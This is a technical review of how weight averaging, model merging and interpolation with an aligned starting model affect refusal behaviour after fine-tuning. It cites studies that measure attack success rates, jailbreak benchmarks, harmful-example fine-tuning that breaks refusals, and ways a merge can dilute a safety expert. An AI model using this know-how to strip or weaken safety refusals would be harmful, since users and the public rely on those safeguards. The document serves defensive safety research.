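An exponential moving average can retain more of the original model, depending on β, the fraction of the old average kept at each step. Developers mostly use such averages to stabilize training. In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) explain that small batches make a language model's output quality swing widely during fine-tuning, and that a moving average smooths the swings but lags behind training because it includes old weights. They propose a correction that removes the lag. However, the lag may help preserve refusals, since the oldest weights are the aligned ones.

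In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a moving average of model weights helps preserve safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, Alpaca and the identity-shifting examples, all of which Qi and colleagues had also used, and gave each resulting model 520 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate, measured by keyword search, with the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational quality, in brackets.

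| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best settings found | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% (4.46) | 4.62% (4.89) | 2.70% (4.33) |
| Alpaca | 18.46% (4.98) | 8.08% (4.67) | 3.08% (5.38) |
| Identity-shifting | 45.77% (3.03) | 0% (3.03) | 0% (4.62) |

Much of the improvement needed no averaging. The middle column shows the results of adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings, which on Dolly accounts for more than 11 of the 13 points. Finding those settings took many training runs, though, while the moving average needs only one. A penalty on large weight changes, which also needs no safety data, lowered the Dolly figure only to 14.42% and left the Alpaca figure unchanged.

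The moving average protected less well against disguised requests. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Dolly and tested them on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written to get around refusals. The attack success rate fell from 57.50% to 37.25% for Llama and from 79.95% to 49.35% for Phi-3, but only from 83.10% to 70.55% for Qwen2.5-3B. On plain harmful requests, the rate for all three was about 3% or lower. A-GEM, a rival method that uses safety examples to block training steps that would undo safety training, lowered Qwen's WildJailbreak rate to 54.45%, but the model then helped with fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so some of the remaining vulnerability may have existed before it.

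The formula Kim and colleagues give does not seem to explain these results. It is the same one used in the CLIP experiments, but they found that β = 0.25 worked best, while the CLIP example used 0.9999. With β = 0.25, the starting model's share of the average is below one in a million after ten steps. One pass through Dolly takes hundreds of steps, so the final average should be almost identical to the last checkpoint and should refuse about as often. The paper also gives β as 0.1 in its description of the set-up.

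Another result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description. Updating the average every five steps instead of every step raised the attack success rate on Dolly from 2.70% to 12.12%. If the average only ran alongside training, as the paper describes, the update frequency should hardly matter at such a low β. The code may have fed the average back into training and so kept the model close to its starting point, but that is a guess. The measured improvement may well be real, but a developer who implements the formula as printed may not reproduce it.

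Kim and colleagues also tried plain interpolation between the fine-tuned and original weights. At α = 0.5, the attack success rate apparently fell below 3%, while the MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady. If so, averaging once at the end of training did about as well as the moving average.

### Averaging models trained for different goals

The models in a soup can be trained for different objectives. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) start from one instruction-tuned model and train several copies by reinforcement learning, each on a different reward. They then average the copies with shares λ₁, ..., λ_N that add up to 1. The user can choose the shares after training by trying different blends, and can change them later without retraining.

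In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of LLaMA-7B to summarise news, one with a reward for completeness and the other with a reward for factual accuracy. Averaging the two copies' weights in different proportions gave a trade-off curve that bowed above the straight line between the copies' scores. The usual alternative is to mix the rewards first and train a separate model for each mixture. On two summarisation datasets, this gave curves that were about as good but required a training run for every point.

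The method depends on an assumption, which Rame and colleagues tested by experiment. For every reward R_k, the blend should score at least as well as the weighted average of its ingredients' scores:

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + ... + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + ... + λ_NR_k(θ_N)

Suppose one copy scores 10 for harmlessness and another, trained only to be helpful, scores 2. Under the assumption, an equal blend scores at least 6. That minimum is useful, but it is well below the safer model's 10. The summarisation rewards also did not measure refusals. Safety also depends on who sets each model's share of the blend. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, *Personalized Soups*, that lets individual users adjust a model to their own values by merging. If one of the merged models supplied the refusals, a user could reduce its share.

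Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured refusals in merged models that included a safety expert. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen 3.5 models of three sizes to produce five "experts", in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They merged the five and tested the result on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. When each expert was trained to its own best validation loss, the equal average refused 7.0% of the requests at 0.8 billion parameters, 12.5% at 2 billion and 25.5% at 4 billion.

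This reverses the toy example, because only one ingredient now has the refusal training and an equal average keeps a fifth of it. Methods that avoid this dilution kept more refusals. Task arithmetic, which multiplies the updates by a tuned factor before combining them, reached 42.0% with the largest model. TIES-Merging, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall before averaging the rest, reached 53.5%. Training the experts for longer widened the gap. The TIES figure rose to 68.5% at three times the usual training length, and the equal average fell to 6.0% at five times.

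The greedy soup refused about as rarely as the equal average, at 23.0% for the largest model. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the greedy procedure, which selected on accuracy, may have left out the safety expert. That could easily happen, but the figures don't establish it. The equal average always includes the safety expert and refused only 2.5 points more often, so a fifth of that expert's update may have made little difference. They report refusal rates only for merged models, not for the safety expert or the starting model, so it is unclear how much merging reduced refusals.

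A somewhat larger share can be enough, at least on another test. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) reports experiments with the multilingual model Aya 23 in which one of the merged models was trained only on safety data. When that model's share was 0.3, the merged model was less harmful than a single model trained on a mixture containing 15% safety data. Raising the share further made the merged model even safer but lowered its general performance. In a related experiment with a curved form of interpolation, merging after supervised fine-tuning cut harm by 58.2% relative to Aya 23, and adding preference training after the merge increased the reduction to 61.2%.

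In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that merged models inherited misalignment as well as expertise from the models they combined. They propose generating synthetic safety data and using it, together with data from each model's own field, to choose how to merge, so that the merge aims to maximise safety along with other skills. This addresses the weakness of the greedy procedure, which protects only what it measures, but it gives up one advantage of averaging, which is that it needs no data.

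### Averaging in released models

Companies also average weights when they build the aligned models that others later fine-tune. For Llama 3, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or training settings at each of three stages: reward model training, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). These averages are soups in the original sense, and Meta gives no safety reason for them where it describes the step.

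Cohere's *Command A* (2025) gives a much fuller account. Merging was central to the post-training of Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model for business use. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model. It then fine-tuned six experts from that model, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual tasks, long documents and answering from retrieved documents, and merged them into one model. Cohere trained six more experts from the merged model, this time with preference data or reinforcement learning, and merged those as well.

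Safety was therefore part of the merge, but Cohere gave mostly practical reasons for merging. Separate teams could work in parallel with their own data and training settings, and Cohere could rebalance the final model's abilities without retraining it. The company used plain weighted averages and searched for the shares by hand, since more complex methods brought no significant improvement. Raising an expert's share usually improved the model in that expert's field. But the shares must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others, and Cohere found the resulting losses much harder to predict. For example, a larger share for mathematics could weaken refusals, which Cohere would discover only by testing the model again. Cohere tracked 500 separate measures and found that evaluating the merges took far more resources than making them.

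Cohere made merges that left out one expert model at a time to find which experts interfered with one another. It also added a little data from other fields to each expert's training, which kept the experts compatible. It concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than how good each one was.

Cohere also interpolated back to an earlier model. Training an expert on short texts often damaged its ability to handle long ones, and merging the expert with the model it came from recovered much of that ability while keeping the new skill. This is the WiSE-FT recipe in a commercial model, but Cohere's example concerns long documents, not refusals. For safety, Cohere relied more on further training. After the second merge, it "polished" the model with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, partly to repair flaws from merging. Cohere reports that this stage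 did more than any other to help the model respond safely and helpfully.

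## Why averaging the weights of two networks can work

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so there is no general reason why the average of two good networks should be good. A very small network shows what can go wrong. It takes a number x, passes it through two hidden units and outputs

v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x)

A network with two hidden ReLU units, no biases, input weights w = (1, −1) and output weights v = (1, 1) computes the absolute value of its input x. Swapping the two units gives w = (−1, 1) and leaves v unchanged, so the network still computes the absolute value. But averaging the weights of the two versions gives w = (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

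The same problem is far greater in large networks. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) explains that the units in a hidden layer of size d can be arranged in d! orders without changing the function the network computes. Separately trained networks usually end up with different orders, so averaging their weights combines units that do unrelated jobs.

### Linear mode connectivity

To see whether two networks can be averaged, researchers measure the error of the blends between them. If E(θ) is the error of a network with weights θ, the barrier between networks A and B is

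max over α of E((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[E(θ_A) + E(θ_B)]

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is about zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues coined the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They tested 30 values of α and allowed a barrier of up to 2 percentage points to account for noise.

In one experiment, pairs of image classifiers started from the same random weights and trained on the same data in different random orders. For all but the smallest network, interpolating between the weights of the two trained copies raised the error to the level of random guessing, so a shared random start was not enough to make averaging work for those networks.

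They then trained a single network for k steps before copying it, and let the two copies finish separately. The barrier disappeared once k reached 3% of training for a small network, ResNet-20, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Copying later also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, so for two of the networks Frankle and colleagues repeated the test with a full-length training run after the copy. The results did not change, so the barrier's disappearance depended on the state of the network at the time of copying.

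Fine-tuning starts long after that point. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared pairs of image networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with pairs trained from random weights. They found no barrier between the fine-tuned networks, but clear barriers between the networks trained from random weights, even when both networks in a pair had started from identical weights. The fine-tuned networks' weights were also closer together. The distance between them was 193 on photographs, against 815 for the pair trained from random weights, but the gap was much smaller on chest X-rays (200 against 255). Pre-training has probably already settled each unit's role, and fine-tuning moves the weights too little to reassign those roles.

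Two networks without a shared start can also be connected. Li (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, learns changes to the weights of both models that align their parts without changing their functions. The method reaches near-zero barriers between medium-sized language models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text. Developers who blend a fine-tuned model with its own starting model rarely need this step. According to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), wide networks and long training seem to favour linear connectivity, which is encouraging for large language models but does not guarantee that any given pair of checkpoints will merge well.

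The definition of a barrier also assumes that both networks are about equally good at the task, but an aligned starting model is usually worse at it than its fine-tuned version. Suppose the starting model gets 40% of the task questions wrong, the fine-tuned model gets 20% wrong, and the error falls steadily between them. The formula gives a barrier of 10 points (40 minus the mean of 30), although no blend is worse than the starting model. For such a pair, a more useful test is whether the error rises above the straight line between the two ends, which may sometimes happen. *MERGETUNE* (2026) depicts a vision-language model and its fine-tuned version as lying in separate low-loss regions with no low-loss connection, and proposes further training to find weights connected to both. The success of WiSE-FT with CLIP suggests that this is not the usual case.

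### The first-order argument

A short calculation shows that averaging the weights of nearby models has almost the same effect as averaging their outputs. This largely explains why a blend of two networks can be better than both, which linear mode connectivity does not explain because it only describes what happens between them.

Take M models with weights θ₁, ..., θ_M and shares λ₁, ..., λ_M that add up to 1. Let θ̄ be their weighted average, and let δ_m = θ_m − θ̄ be the step from the average to model m. These steps cancel out:

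λ₁δ₁ + ... + λ_Mδ_M = θ̄ − θ̄ = 0

Let f(x; θ) be the output for input x, and let ∇f be its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. If f is smooth, its output near θ̄ is

f(x; θ_m) = f(x; θ̄) + ∇f(x; θ̄)·δ_m + O(‖δ_m‖²)

The last term stands for an error that shrinks with the square of the distance. Multiplying each model's equation by its share and adding them up gives

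Σ λ_m f(x; θ_m) = f(x; θ̄) + ∇f(x; θ̄)·(Σ λ_mδ_m) + O(D²)

where D is the largest distance from any model to the average. The bracket is zero, so the middle term vanishes. The average of the outputs therefore equals the output of the averaged network, up to an error of order D².

For a starting model and its fine-tuned version, the steps from the blend are −αΔ and (1 − α)Δ. Carrying the expansion one term further shows how large the error is:

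average of outputs − output of blend ≈ ½α(1 − α) ΔᵀHΔ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the output curves as the weights change. In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by two weights, moving both from 1 to 3 gave a gap of 1, which is exactly what the formula gives. Moving both only from 1 to 2 halves the update and reduces the gap to 0.25, a quarter of its earlier size.

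A language model's output f is its set of scores for the next token, given the text so far, so the argument covers one token at a time. Once the blend chooses a different token than the averaged scores would have, the two continue from different text, and the calculation no longer compares them. The argument therefore supports claims about next-token scores better than claims about whole responses.

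### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

If a weight average behaves like an ensemble, the standard theory of ensembles should apply to it. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked this out for M models that come from the same kind of training run, with random differences in settings and data order. They measure squared error on a test set that may differ from the training data. The expected error of the equal average is

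E[bias² + (1/M)·variance + ((M − 1)/M)·covariance] + O(D̄²)

*Bias* is the gap between the right answer and the mean prediction over all possible runs. Averaging does not change it because the runs have this error in common.

*Variance* is how much the prediction scatters from run to run. Averaging M models divides it by M.

*Covariance* measures how much models from two runs err in the same direction on the same input. If all the models make identical predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging does not reduce the error.

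The last term, *locality*, comes from the first-order argument. D̄² is the expected squared distance between the average and the model farthest from it, and the decomposition is useful only while the locality term stays small.

In an invented example, four models each have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, and the covariance between any two of them is 1. A single model has an expected error of 1 + 4 = 5. The weight-averaged model has an expected error of 1 + 4/4 + (3/4 × 1) = 2.75, plus the locality term. If the covariance were 4, the averaged model's error would be 5, plus the locality term.

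Ramé and colleagues link each of these terms to a kind of change in the data. Variance is large when the inputs look unfamiliar, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on paintings, so averaging helps in such cases. Bias is large when the model learned a rule from the training data that no longer holds. Weight averaging failed on a set of coloured digits where the link between colour and label reverses at test time. Bias also includes errors on kinds of input that the training data didn't cover.

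That last part matters for refusals because ordinary task data contain no harmful requests. If most fine-tuning runs lose refusals, that shared loss is bias, so a soup retains it, as in the earlier toy updates.

The decomposition does not strictly apply to interpolation with the starting model, since the two models do not come from the same kind of run. But the first-order argument still holds, so if the starting model has bias b₀ and the fine-tuned model has bias b₁, the blend has a bias of about (1 − α)b₀ + αb₁. On harmful requests the aligned starting model should have the smaller bias, so blending can reduce an error that would remain in a soup.

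The decomposition also suggests choosing models that make different mistakes, but experiments support this only up to a point. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling*, built averages from pools of 40 fine-tuned image models. Their most thorough method tried every remaining model at each step and added the one that helped most. The first few models it added tended to make different errors from the current average. However, a method that tried the most different models first did worse, and the benefit levelled off after about five models. Distance in weight space predicted the thorough method's choices even more strongly than difference in errors did. Some distance within a connected region therefore seems to help, even though it appears in the locality term only as a source of error.

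### The feature-diversity account

An average can also be right where both of its ingredients are wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found many such cases when they examined WiSE-FT blends of CLIP on shifted image sets. (Yong Lin, the first author, also led the work on the alignment tax.)

Their explanation starts from the clues, or features, that a model uses. An animal's shape identifies it reliably. Its background and fur are spurious features, which match the label in training but need not do so elsewhere. Suppose that in training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows stand on grass, and camels have brown fur. One model relies on shape and background and another on shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

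| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model is wrong, but the average is right, because the models agree on the dog and disagree about the mistake.

Lin and colleagues formalize this as a classification problem with three classes. Each reliable feature always indicates the true class. In the shifted data, each spurious feature still indicates the true class with probability 1 − p and otherwise indicates one of the three classes at random, so it indicates each wrong class with probability p/3. In their simplest case, two models each use two reliable and three spurious features and have no features in common.

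If p = 0.9, each spurious feature of a dog picture votes "cow" with probability 0.3. Leaving ties aside, a single model ranks "cow" above "dog" only if all three of its spurious features vote "cow", which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. The average of the two models has four reliable votes for "dog" and six spurious votes. "Cow" now needs at least five of those six, with none for "dog", which has a probability of 7 × 0.3⁶, or about 0.5%. The average uses more spurious features than either model, but it is less likely that enough of them vote for the same wrong class to outnumber the reliable votes.

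In the toy model, averaging weights also has a different effect from averaging outputs. The classifier multiplies two sets of weights, one that selects features and one that scores them. If only one model uses a feature, averaging the weights halves both, so the feature keeps a quarter of its original strength. Averaging the outputs would leave it with half. Features that both models use keep their full strength either way. If refusals depended on features that only the starting model still used, those features would, by the same arithmetic, keep (1 − α)² of their strength in a blend. Task features found only in the fine-tuned model would keep α² of theirs.

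The more confident model tends to determine a blend's answer, so overconfidence can make the blend less accurate. The smaller fine-tuned CLIP model was right on only 37% of ImageNet-A pictures, but its average confidence was above 70%. Lin and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it with two techniques that discourage overconfidence, softened labels and mixed pairs of training images. Blending the result with the original model raised average accuracy on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before blending gave nearly the same benefit, which supports the explanation that overconfidence was reducing accuracy.

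Several assumptions behind this account fail for text generation. The toy model makes one choice among a few fixed classes, whereas a language model makes a long series of choices, each of which affects the next. The toy model also assumes that training data is unlimited, that each feature is either used or ignored, that features don't overlap in what they encode, and that both networks learn the same task. Perhaps the most serious problem for safety is the assumption that spurious features mislead the model independently and at random, because someone who writes a prompt to get around refusals is trying to make many of them favor the same wrong answer at once.

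The alignment-tax study by Lin and colleagues relaxes one of these assumptions by letting the two models learn different tasks. It concludes that averaging should help most in layers where the tasks share features, which fits its finding about the layers nearest the input. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory concerns classification. They also measure success by the mean change in accuracy over the two tasks, so a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

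### High learning rates, long training and large updates

If weight averaging works because it imitates an ensemble, it should fail when the models' weights are too far apart, while the ensemble should still work. Ramé and colleagues tested this with averages of 20 models trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs. The table gives accuracy on artworks, in per cent.

| Fine-tuning runs | Weight average | Ensemble |
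|---|---|---|
| Same initial classifier, similar settings | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different initial classifiers, similar settings | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Same initial classifier, extreme settings | 56.6 | 64.3 |

In the first row, the weight average is slightly better than the ensemble. In the second, only the final layer's starting weights differed between runs, and this was enough to make the ensemble better than the weight average. The extreme settings included learning rates up to about six times the highest in the similar runs. They made the individual models worse, which lowered both columns, but the weight average fell much more than the ensemble. This is good evidence for the locality term.

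Later work mostly agrees that high learning rates make merging harder. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports that merging becomes unstable or fails when the learning rate is too large, or when weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, is too strong. A small learning rate keeps the models' weights close together, but the smallest rate does not always produce the best merge. In *CABS+* (2026), merged models scored 79.15% when the learning rate was 10⁻⁶, peaked at 81.30% at 2 × 10⁻⁵, and declined again at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The paper attributes the low score at 10⁻⁶ to updates that overlapped heavily and interfered with one another, though the models may also have learned less at that rate.

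Long fine-tuning does similar damage. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) merged versions of T5-Base, an older language model, fine-tuned on seven language tasks. Every merging method except plain averaging worked best with models trained for only 256 steps, and further training lowered performance by more than 2.4%. Briefly trained models merged by simple task arithmetic beat longer-trained ones merged by the more complex TIES method.

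Crisostomi gives a reason for this. If fine-tuning consists of a single gradient step on the whole dataset, with learning rate η, the update is exactly

Δ = −η∇L(θ₀)

where L is the task loss. Adding the updates for several tasks then equals one step of training on all of them together. With more passes through the data, each model computes its gradients at weights that the other models never visit, and an error of order η² appears, which depends on the curvature of the loss and grows with longer fine-tuning. The single-step case also has a consequence for interpolation. Multiplying the update by α gives the same weights as training with a learning rate of αη, so blending offers nothing that gentler training would not. Any advantage it has must come from longer runs, where this simple picture is less accurate.

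The effect of large updates is harder to isolate, because they usually come with high learning rates or long training. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) added a penalty on large gradients, which kept image models closer to their pre-trained weights, and found that merged accuracy improved by only 0.41 on average. In the experiments with LoRA adapters in *Will it Merge?* (2026), merging did less harm on tasks where the starting model already performed well, and this prior knowledge predicted success better than the properties of the weights did. A developer who teaches a model something new should therefore expect blending to remove more of it. That would also fit the failures with specialist programming and reasoning models, whose skills were partly new.

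### Average performance and rare requests

All these accounts predict performance averaged over a set of inputs, and harmful requests may be a tiny part of that set. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and a blended model answers all of them. If its other responses are unchanged, its average error rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues used a tolerance of 2 points, twenty times as large, so the two models would still count as linearly connected under their test.

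A connection on the task also does not imply that two models treat harmful requests alike. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that models which cannot be linearly connected must work by different mechanisms. The converse does not follow, so connected models can also work differently. An aligned model and its fine-tuned version might have a low task loss everywhere on the line between them, while refusals disappear abruptly at some α. Researchers can check for this by measuring the attack success rate along the line in place of the error E.

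## What is guaranteed about safety between two models

Very little about a blend's safety is certain before it is tested. The blend is the aligned starting model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1, so any measurements of those two models hold exactly at those points. A network's scores change continuously with its weights, so if the model always picks the highest-scoring token and no two tokens tie, a small enough change in α leaves its responses to a fixed list of requests unchanged. A blend with a small enough α therefore refuses every request on the list that the starting model refuses. This argument does not establish how small α must be, and the threshold could be 0.3 or 0.0001. The same argument applies close enough to α = 1, where blends answer exactly the harmful requests on the list that the fine-tuned model answers.

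For blends further from either model, there are only observations, such as the WiSE-FT results on images, and a common assumption that a blend's safety falls somewhere between that of the two models.

### Random routing as a baseline

A developer who has both models can get a compromise without blending them. They can keep both and send each request to the fine-tuned model with probability α and otherwise to the starting model. If the two models score S₀ and S₁ on a test, the expected score is

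(1 − α)S₀ + αS₁

This is exact for any score that is a share of requests, including task accuracy and attack success rate. Random routing therefore reaches every point on the straight line between the two ends of the trade-off curve. It needs more memory than a blend because both models must stay loaded, but each request runs on only one of them. Blending is worth using to trade task skill against safety only where it does better than this line.

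A fair comparison of blending and routing holds task performance equal, not α. In the earlier invented example, the starting model has 60% accuracy and a 5% attack success rate, and the fine-tuned model has 80% and 45%. A blend with 72% accuracy and a 35% attack success rate is worse than routing with α = 0.6, which also gives 72% accuracy but only a 29% attack success rate. This is true even though the blend's attack success rate is ten points lower than the fine-tuned model's.

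The line applies to single requests, and routing is weaker against people who retry. With α = 0.5, someone who sends a request five times has a 97% chance of reaching the fine-tuned model at least once. A blend that always picks the highest-scoring token gives the same response each time the request is repeated.

In the image experiments, WiSE-FT was at least as accurate as random routing at every α. Wortsman and colleagues observed this but did not prove it, and they left the exact shape of the error between the two models as an open problem. A safety trade-off involves two measures, and a blend can do better than random routing on one while doing far worse on the other.

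In a toxicity test by Hu and colleagues, blending two models' weights was less safe than splitting requests between the models would be. On ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 and the raw model 43.2. Routing 10% of requests to the raw model would give 82.1, but a blend of 90% instruction-tuned and 10% raw weights scored 58.2. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures are 80.6 and 58.1.

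In return, the Gemma blend's calibration error on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 0.53 to 0.43, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. But routing a fifth of the requests to the raw model would bring that error down to about 0.43 or lower and still score 77.8 on ToxiGen, which makes routing clearly better than that blend on these two measures.

### A linear model of refusal

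A simple model of a single request shows when blending can work. It starts from the refusal margin, which Guo and colleagues measure at the first token of the response. They list tokens that typically open a refusal and tokens that typically open a compliant answer. The margin is

m = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

When the margin m is positive, the refusal score is higher than the compliance score. In the aligned model they studied, the average margin on harmful requests became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, refusal scores still rose through the layers, but compliance scores rose earlier and went higher, and the average margin never became positive.

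Let m₀ be the margin in the starting model and m₁ the margin in the fine-tuned model, for one harmful request. Suppose the margin changes linearly with α:

m(α) = (1 − α)m₀ + αm₁

If the starting model refuses (m₀ > 0) and the fine-tuned model complies (m₁ < 0), the response flips where m(α) = 0. Solving for α gives

α* = m₀ / (m₀ − m₁)

Suppose m₀ = 4 and fine-tuning lowers the margin to m₁ = −1. Then α* = 4/5 = 0.8, so blends refuse the request until the fine-tuned model's share reaches 80%. If fine-tuning instead lowers the margin to m₁ = −12, then α* = 4/16 = 0.25.

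Now suppose the blend performs the new task only when α is above 0.25. In the first case, any α between 0.25 and 0.8 gives a model that performs the task and still refuses. In the second, every blend that performs the task has lost the refusal, so no α gives both.

The fine-tuned model's attack success rate cannot distinguish these cases, because the model complies with the request in both. The effect of blending depends on how far fine-tuning pushed the margin below zero. Ordinary task data probably push it less far than examples of harmful compliance do, but that has to be tested.

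### Where the linear model bends

The linear assumption relies on the first-order argument for weight averaging, which holds only when the update is small. Even when every token's score is linear in α, the margin can be nonlinear, because the highest-scoring token among the refusals or among the compliant openings can change as α changes.

A simple way to add curvature is to let the margin at α = 0.5 fall b below the straight line:

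m(α) = (1 − α)m₀ + αm₁ − 4bα(1 − α)

The extra term is zero for both models, so measuring them gives no information about it. The table gives the value of α at which the refusal disappears.

| Margins | Margin 1 lower at the midpoint (b = 1) | Linear (b = 0) | Margin 1 higher at the midpoint (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₀ = 4, m₁ = −1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| m₀ = 4, m₁ = −12 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

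The same bend moves the flip much more in the first case, where the margin approaches zero slowly. In the second case, a favourable bend creates a narrow usable range between 0.25 and 0.30.

There is some evidence that margins in real models are not linear. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small weight changes. For one set of weights in the last layer, their measure was 11.2 times as high after fine-tuning as before, compared with 1.2 times as high for science questions. The measure is a squared slope, so the slope for refusals became about 3.3 times as steep. If the margin were perfectly linear, one might expect this slope to stay the same. However, a probability close to 100% barely responds to changes in the underlying scores, so part of the increase may have occurred because refusals were no longer nearly certain.

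Random sampling also makes the change from refusal to compliance gradual. If the model chooses between one refusal token and one compliance token in proportion to their probabilities, it refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)) at margin m. With m₀ = 4 and m₁ = −1, the margin at α = 0.5 is 1.5 and the model refuses about 82% of the time. A test that always takes the top token would count this request as safe, although the model would comply on nearly one in five attempts when sampled.

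The first token also does not determine the whole response. Guo and colleagues report that forcing a fixed refusal-style opening cut the attack success rate by 50%. The opening evidently has a strong influence, but if it determined the whole response, the rate would have dropped to almost zero.

### From single requests to the attack success curve

Each harmful request has its own α*. At a given α, the blend answers the requests whose α* is below α, and any that the starting model already answered. Under the linear model, the attack success curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of α* over the requests.

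In an invented example, the starting model refuses 100 harmful requests, each with a margin of 4. Fine-tuning changes the margins as follows:

| Number of requests | Margin after fine-tuning | α* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −12 | 0.25 |
| 30 | −4 | 0.50 |
| 30 | −1 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1 | None: still refused |

The blend's attack success rate is 0% up to α = 0.25, then 20% up to 0.5, 50% up to 0.8 and 80% after that. Random routing between the same two models gives a rate of 80% × α, which is about 40% near α = 0.5. The blend's rate is 20% just below that point and 50% just above it, so a result at a single α can make blending look much better or much worse than routing.

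If the values of α* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the curve would be a straight line and blending would match routing on safety at every α. If the flips cluster at high α, the curve stays flat before it steepens, which leaves a wide range of safe blends, whereas flips clustered at low α make it rise steeply at first and leave only a narrow range. With more complicated bends than the one above, a request can also flip more than once as α grows, so the attack success rate need not rise steadily.

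### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found a flat region followed by a steep edge when they changed the weights of aligned models at random. They drew a random number for every weight and rescaled the numbers in each layer to match the overall size of that layer's weights. They then added t times the result to the model. At t = 0.1, the change to each layer is a tenth as long as the layer's own weight vector. For each tested value of t from −0.5 to 0.5, they gave the changed model 80 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and counted refusals by keyword.

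All four models they tested, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna families, kept refusing at about their original rate while t was small. Beyond a certain distance, the attack success rate rose abruptly, almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin. It also appeared with a second list of requests and with a safety classifier instead of keywords, and it was wider for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 than for the 7-billion one. Scores on three general knowledge tests changed more gradually, with no such flat region.

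High attack success reflected some fluent compliance as well as broken text. Along one random direction, Llama-2-7B-chat still refused a request about computer viruses at t = 0.25 but complied fluently at t = −0.25. It wrote nonsense only when t was near 0.5 or −0.5.

The basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE, which is 100 minus the attack success rate, averaged over random changes to the weights. Removing the default system prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8.

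They then fine-tuned two of the models on openly harmful examples for five epochs, training all the weights. The table gives the attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Peng and colleagues argue that VISAGE predicts how vulnerable a model is to fine-tuning, because Llama-2 had the higher score and stayed safer. But they compared only two models, the gap between them was at most four points, and fine-tuning on ten examples broke the safety of both.

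When 100 safe examples were added to the 100 harmful ones, the attack success rate was only 0.2% for Llama-2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. The proposed explanation is that the safe examples kept the models inside the basin. This is nearly circular, because a model is judged to be inside the basin if it still refuses harmful requests. To predict the outcome, a developer would need to know how far the basin extends in the direction that training moves the weights.

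### Random changes and trained updates

Random changes are a poor guide to that distance. Let g be the gradient of the refusal margin, which lists how fast the margin changes with each weight, and let δ be a change to the weights with length L. To first order, the new margin is

m₀ + g·δ

The most harmful change of length L points directly against g and lowers the margin by ‖g‖L. A random change of the same length is nearly perpendicular to g, so it typically moves the margin by only about ‖g‖L/√n, where n is the number of weights. With 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000, so by this estimate a random change would have to be tens of thousands of times longer to do the same damage. A basin can therefore be wide in random directions and still be very narrow in a few directions.

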